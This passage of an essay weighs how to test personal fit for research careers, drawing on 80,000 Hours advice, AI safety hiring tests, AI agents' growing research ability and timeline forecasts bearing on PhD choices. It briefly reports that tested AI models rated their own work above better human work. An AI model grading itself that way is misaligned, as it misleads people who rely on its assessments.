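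The milestones also fit some fields badly. A person with a laptop can say something new about the history of philanthropy in their spare time, but a would-be virologist needs a laboratory. Both versions of the fourth milestone allow for "dissidents", whose work leaves the main organisations uninterested or defensive while other people notice and offer help. Organisations are also uninterested in bad work, so offers of help are the more useful sign.

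### An example at one day a week

If an economics student with free Saturdays starts with Hilton's question about the chance of a pandemic worse than COVID-19, she will probably get the comments in Nuño Sempere's *Frank feedback given to very junior researchers* (2021), a template he wrote after noticing that he kept giving the same advice. His main criticism is that beginners are too ambitious. Many considerations could reverse their conclusions, and they have identified only a few. He also finds that they rely too much on secondary sources and propose measures without saying who would carry them out. He recommends choosing a smaller question and stating clearly how long the work took and how confident the writer is.

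So she looks at how governments have paid for vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. She spends two months on a critique of one paper, three more on a fact post about past purchases, and the rest of the year on a literature review that ends with her own view of which contracts work best. This takes about 50 days of work. A lecturer sees the critique within weeks. She sends the review to two economists who have published on vaccine markets and to an official who has bought vaccines. She asks them which claim is weakest, whether they learned anything, and how the work compares with that of students who went on to do good research.

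She has good reason to continue if she has used most of her Saturdays, if the economists argue with her conclusions instead of listing beginners' mistakes, and especially if one of them uses her figures or offers her work. She has reason to stop if she avoided writing for months even when someone was expecting a draft, or if the review repeats faults that people had already pointed out in the critique. An unoriginal first piece would mean little, and so would making the mistakes on Sempere's list, which are common enough that he needed a template. Even someone with excellent fit might need another year or two to reach all four milestones, so she only has to decide now whether to keep her Saturdays free, and can decide about a research career later.

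### Misleading results

Hilton warns that people who struggle may be in the wrong environment, and suggests trying several research jobs before giving up. He links to a podcast in which Robert Long, a philosopher who works on consciousness and AI, talks to Luisa Rodriguez, who has written reports on nuclear war. In 2019 Rodriguez was studying the collapse of civilisation and felt so much like an impostor that she couldn't type anything. She and Long spoke every day for months, and she set herself goals with money attached, which she thinks ended with her paying him hundreds of dollars. She later helped him in a similar way, because he kept feeling that a project wasn't finished until he had solved the whole problem.

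In 80,000 Hours' *My experience with imposter syndrome*, Rodriguez writes that as a research assistant she put off showing William MacAskill her drafts for months, so she didn't get his feedback when it would have been most useful. In another job, she qualified her findings so heavily that readers couldn't tell what she thought.

Hilton's list of signs includes the ability to work without a manager or many deadlines. Neither Rodriguez nor Long reliably had it, but both produced substantial research once someone else was checking on them. They may not be unusual, as Rodriguez guesses that fewer than 10% of the people she knows would finish even a forum post as quickly as they would like. Missing the first milestone while working alone is therefore weak evidence of a poor fit, but the evidence is much stronger if the person had a deadline and a reader. *Some advice on independent research*,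 based on about a year of such research alongside a PhD, describes some great experiences and a worry that bad ones were putting other people off.

People can also spend too long blaming their environment. Long has sometimes tried new note-taking apps and timers when the real problem was that he didn't care about the subject. Trying several research jobs can also take years. The economist who disliked leading projects finished the PhD as fast as they could, but still spent four or five years hating the job. They think it may have been a reasonable gamble, because their present job in the technology industry requires either an economics PhD or long experience in a related field. If they were starting again, they would look for ways to "fail early".

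That is difficult if nobody tells you that you are failing. Hilton's best addition to Karnofsky's milestones is his advice to let reviewers say you are doing badly, although asking may not be enough. *Probably tell your friends when they make big mistakes*, a post its author calls speculation, argues that the people who know most about someone's work, such as mentors and funders, are often badly placed to criticise it. They may not want to spoil the relationship, or may fear that a junior person will take a passing doubt too seriously. The author finds this particularly sad in short research fellowships, many of which exist to help people test their fit.

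Sempere's readers disagreed about how blunt to be. Some wanted more encouragement, and one who had managed software engineers argued that specific praise is also useful information. Sempere reports that the people he criticised generally said they found it valuable, though people also say that to be polite. Reviewers' actions are probably a better guide than their comments, since a busy researcher who asks to see the next draft is giving up time to read it.

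Critics have disagreed about whether 80,000 Hours gives fit too little weight or too much. Ngo wished he had given fit more weight, and thought 80,000 Hours gave it too little. A philosopher replied that he had discovered almost by accident that he was good at things he had never trained in, and that he would have explored more if he had given fit less weight. An 80,000 Hours staff member answered that fit was very important but hard to predict, so people should be prepared to try several areas, and promised more practical advice on assessing it.

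When 80,000 Hours announced the skills series, a reader objected to using favourite school subjects as a guide to what to study. The reader had become a mechanical engineer because they liked physics at school, and only later found that they enjoyed software and data analysis, which their school had never taught. The staff agreed and said they wanted people to explore more. Hilton's signs have the same problem, since people can't become obsessed with a field they have never come across, though he does warn readers against limiting themselves to the subject of their first degree.

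His advice not to rule yourself out too early is harder to reconcile with his view that people should judge a research career mainly by their chances of a really big success, because if a few researchers produce much of the value, most people who try will not be among them. The two are compatible as long as trying research takes little commitment. A student giving up her Saturdays can stop whenever the results are poor, so even a small chance of discovering an excellent fit may be worth the time. Someone starting a doctorate needs better odds, or a good use for the degree if research doesn't work out.

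Hilton never says when to stop. His milestones describe the progress of people who are an excellent fit, and outside academia they don't involve any comparison with other researchers, although personal fit is by definition a comparison. Someone who reaches all four after five years of working only on Saturdays has shown they can do research, but still has to work out whether they would do more good in another job.

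## Using the advice in AI safety, governance and strategy research, 2023 to 2026

General signs of fit are little help to someone who wants to work on AI. In the 80,000 Hours profile, Hilton says little about AI beyond calling expert researchers a likely bottleneck, putting machine learning at the top of his list of promising fields, and mentioning Ajeya Cotra, Neel Nanda and Chris Olah as people who have done well. The practical tests of fit are in separate career reviews.

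### Three successful people

Nanda, the mathematics graduate who hated writing papers, led a team at Google DeepMind at the age of 26, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*. By August 2026 Olah was leading Anthropic's work on interpretability, which tries to explain why AI models behave as they do. Cotra, who had worked on forecasting transformative AI, had since appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast to discuss AI companies' plans to use AI to make AI safe.

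Hilton, who also wrote the technical review, says in it that the vast majority of people who lead research have a PhD. Two of the three examples are exceptions, since Nanda went from a mathematics degree to internships and then DeepMind, and Olah has no degree. Their careers show that people can enter the field without a PhD, but not how many equally talented people tried and failed. All three also started when the field was very small. Hilton estimated that about 300 people were doing technical work on existential risks from AI in 2022, with a 90% range of 76 to 536.

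Olah's explanation of his success is more useful to readers than the fact that he has no degree. He says in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad* that many of his early contributions were illustrations of complicated ideas. He wasn't exceptional at machine learning or drawing, but for a while he may have been the best in the world at combining them. Readers can look for unusual combinations of their own skills, though it is much easier to tell in hindsight which ones were valuable.

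The claim about a bottleneck also needs qualifying. Hilton lists a shortage of managers as a reason technical safety jobs are hard to get. An organisation can badly need researchers and still turn beginners away because nobody has time to supervise them. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd said that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had about 30 promising projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter. He said more technical researchers would still be great, but that many organisations named operations as their biggest shortage when 80,000 Hours surveyed them. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, told the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest gains now come from finding "amplifiers", roughly people who make other researchers more productive by managing and communicating well.

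### Tests for technical researchers

Most technical safety research falls between empirical work, which involves experiments on existing AI models, and theoretical work, which uses mathematics and careful argument to study future ones. Hilton also distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from contributors, who mainly carry out the research, and his tests differ by role.

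| Role | Test | What it tells you |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer at Google DeepMind | Reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, and share the team's interests | The team would probably want to interview you |
| Software engineer at Anthropic | Add a complex feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a very serious bug, in a few weeks | One hiring manager would interview you straight away |
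| Theorist | Could you have got into a top-10 PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if you had spent your degree preparing for it? | A decent indication of fit |
| Research lead | Publish something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference | Roughly what a top-20 machine learning PhD programme expects |

In 2023, the Alignment Research Center was one of the few organisations hiring theorists, and it was open to people with no research background. It looked for people who were creative, for example in coming up with ideas for solving open problems; had experience designing algorithms, proving theorems or making concepts precise; had a broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science; and had already thought a lot about how to make AI systems do what people intend.

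All these tests remain in the August 2026 copy, though 80,000 Hours lists an update to the page in August 2024. The short guide to who should apply for which role also matches the one in *AI safety technical research career review*, a copy of the 2023 text. Most of the changes are small. For example, the 2023 text gave the figure of 300 people as current, and the page now dates it to 2022. Hilton states the Anthropic test twice on the same page. The second version drops "complex" from the description of the feature and calls the bug only serious, which makes the test a good deal easier.

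Unlike Hilton's general milestones, the two engineering tests come with a pass mark from someone who hires. They are also fairly quick, since 300 hours is about seven and a half weeks of full-time work, or nine months of Saturdays, once you know enough programming and machine learning to begin. But employers only promised an interview, so passing is little evidence of how you would compare with people already doing the job. Reproducing a paper also means working on a question that someone else has already chosen and answered, which is reasonable preparation for a contributor but doesn't show whether you could lead.

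Hilton says leads need stronger research taste and theoretical understanding, but his test for leads is mostly a count of papers, and a paper's third author may have had no part in choosing its question. Hilton's exercise for would-be theorists comes closer to testing taste. They read about one topic for 10 to 100 hours, then spend about as long trying to come up with new ideas on it.

Some of this work may do harm, which Hilton calls the most important downside of the career. Researchers disagree so strongly about technical approaches that some think others' strategies increase the risk, and the best places to learn machine learning engineering are often companies that are making AI more powerful. If the average impact of the work is negative, the formula that multiplies it by personal fit implies that a talented person does more damage than an average one. So people need to judge the work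 as well as their ability to do it.

### One month alone

80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* is a newer review for people who want to help governments and companies decide what to do about AI. Some researchers develop policies and weigh their costs. Others study whether a policy could pass, who would support it and how to enforce it. Technical researchers study topics such as security at AI companies and controls on computing power, and forecasters measure how fast AI is improving.

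Researchers in all these areas need to find important questions, write clearly for a particular audience, make decisions with limited information and learn from people who disagree with them. Some roles also require technical AI skills or experience of politics. 80,000 Hours considers previous research experience, including coursework and independent projects, the most important qualification.

The review opens with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank whose researchers began studying export controls and other AI policies in 2019, when few policymakers cared. When governments later wanted advice, its researchers testified to Congress, and its founding director became an adviser to the president. Its history is a good argument for starting early. However, several experts told 80,000 Hours that a lot of AI governance research may prove useless, and that even afterwards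 it is hard to know whether research affected a policy or whether the policy was good. The same doubt applies to the think tank, because its researchers clearly had access to people in power, but that doesn't show that their advice made anyone safer.

80,000 Hours suggests that beginners test their fit by publishing analyses on a blog and asking people they respect for comments. It advises against putting much more time into researching alone if, after about a month, they have had no positive feedback and don't feel they are making much progress. That sounds far stricter than Hilton's guideline, under which someone with excellent fit has a year of full-time work to reach his four milestones.

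The two rules are compatible because the first month is only for deciding whether to continue without a mentor. 80,000 Hours suggests a fellowship or graduate programme as an alternative. Someone could do badly in the first month, find a supervisor and still reach the milestones within the year.

The month makes most sense as about 20 days of work. The economics student with only her Saturdays would get four days of work in a calendar month, barely enough to read the literature on one question. Twenty Saturdays would take her through her critique and most of her fact post. She would have to show people her work much sooner than Karnofsky does, and she should send it to particular people, because silence from strangers online doesn't mean they thought it was bad. If experts can't tell whether research is useful even years later, good comments could show that her facts and reasoning are sound,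 but not that her research will be useful.

80,000 Hours adds that most research is fairly independent, so it probably won't suit people who can only be productive in a close team. This is too broad for AI, since 80,000 Hours' technical review describes empirical safety research as work that teams tend to do together. A programmer who makes no progress alone on a policy essay might do very well in such a team.

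Fellowships offer funding, training, contacts and a mentor. Many policy fellowships require an advanced degree, though some take people straight from college. A few people have moved into policy without a fellowship. In *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy*, a programmer who had expected to spend years building skills and connections describes finding a job in AI policy three months after leaving software. The writer warns that the story may not apply to anyone else. It also has the same weakness as Hilton's examples, since people who look for three months and find nothing are less likely to write about it.

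### When an AI agent can write the code

Hiring managers can no longer safely assume, as they could in 2023, that an applicant who reproduced a paper wrote most of the code. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's AI agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

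An applicant might now reproduce a paper mostly by giving instructions to an AI agent, and the finished code wouldn't show it. But an agent that fails at half of all three-hour tasks can't be trusted with a project of several hundred hours. Someone has to divide up the work and notice mistakes, which in machine learning often make a result slightly worse without stopping the program. Reproducing a paper therefore now tests the applicant's ability to check code more than the ability to write it. That may be closer to the job, but employers can no longer tell from the code alone how much of the checking the applicant did. They could find out by asking the applicant to explain a decision or find an error the interviewer has planted.

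They would also have to consider what each applicant could afford, because someone practising at home has far less help from AI than the people they hope to join. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $530,000 over 220 working days. That is more than twice the $222,000 that Hilton gives as the median pay for a San Francisco Bay Area software engineer in 2020.

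Judgement has been harder to automate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. These are weaknesses in what Hilton calls research taste, and in Shockley's steps of finding a good problem and recognising a worthwhile result.

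The models also ranked their own output above better work by people. A beginner therefore shouldn't treat a model's praise for an essay as evidence of fit, especially if the model helped write it, and still needs human readers for Hilton's third milestone.

These weaknesses may not last long. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on a detailed marking scheme for such tasks. Three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%. These results come from one small organisation, but it would be unwise to plan a whole career around what the models could not do in November 2026.

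For the next few years, though, they favour the skills of a research lead over those of a contributor who mainly writes code. Todd similarly told Qureshi that messy judgement calls should become more valuable, and that engineers who review AI-written code are busier than ever. But many beginners learn judgement by doing routine work, and if agents take over that work, fewer people may be able to rise from contributor to lead. A PhD, which Hilton values mainly as practice in setting and carrying out a research agenda, could then become more useful, although there also seems to be less time to finish one.

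### Is there time for a PhD?

In the technical review, 80,000 Hours still makes its 2023 argument that whether to take a PhD doesn't depend much on when transformative AI arrives. Hilton thought it could plausibly arrive by the end of the 2030s, and a PhD takes four to six years. He reasoned that people's fit for different roles varies so much that choosing the right path matters more than a delay, especially as some roles require a PhD. He also argued that nobody knew when transformative AI would arrive, which lowered the expected loss from waiting. His most important reason was that a doctoral student can do useful work from early on and can leave if AI starts to advance faster.

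Forecasts have changed a lot since then. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only a slight further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI.

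Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising) and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. They published quickly and warned of possible errors in their modelling, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Such a large revision within three months is a reason not to treat 2027 as settled. But the forecast could be wrong by several years and still matter a great deal to a student who starts a PhD in 2027, because they will finish between 2031 and 2033.

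A simple model shows why. Suppose a contributor produces one unit of value a year. A student produces half a unit a year during a five-year PhD, and then k units a year as a research lead. If human research remains valuable for T years in total, and T is more than five, the PhD is better when

k > (T − 2.5) / (T − 5)

Someone who expected in 2023 to have until the end of 2039 had about 16 years, so the PhD only had to make them 1.23 times as productive as a contributor to match the value of taking the job. With ten years, it has to make them 1.5 times as productive, and with six years, 3.5 times. With five years or fewer, it cannot match the job unless the work they do as a student is at least as valuable.

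Uncertainty strengthens the case for the PhD. Todd mentioned that Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%. If there is a 60% chance that human research stays valuable for only two more years, and a 40% chance that it does so for 16, the PhD has to make someone only 36% more productive to be worthwhile, because most of their expected working years come from the slower scenario. But work done just before a rapid transformation may be unusually important. If each year of work in the fast scenario is worth ten times as much as a year in the slow one, the PhD has to make them 2.6 times as productive.

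Todd's advice depends on who is asking. He described futures ranging from artificial general intelligence by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and said that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest date. A senior government official can do a lot immediately, whereas a new graduate has much less influence now and more reason to prepare for the later scenarios. He also described how to move into work on AI risk within months by taking an introductory course, talking to people at the organisations, producing a piece of work to show employers, and applying for many jobs. His estimate that people could get in within "just a couple of months" referred to operations, communications and policy. Someone without a quantitative background is much less likely to become a technical researcher that quickly, although Hilton has seen exceptionally talented people move from other quantitative fields in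 under a year.

Being able to leave early is probably the best argument for starting a PhD now. A speaker in *How to be an AI safety research engineer* says a PhD is sometimes worth starting but not finishing, and advises students to accept an offer of serious research at a lab if they get one. But people don't always leave as readily as Hilton suggests. The economist who hated leading research, for example, stayed to the end. So a student starting in 2027 would do well to choose a supervisor and a project that make the first two years worthwhile even without the degree, and to decide in advance what would make them leave.
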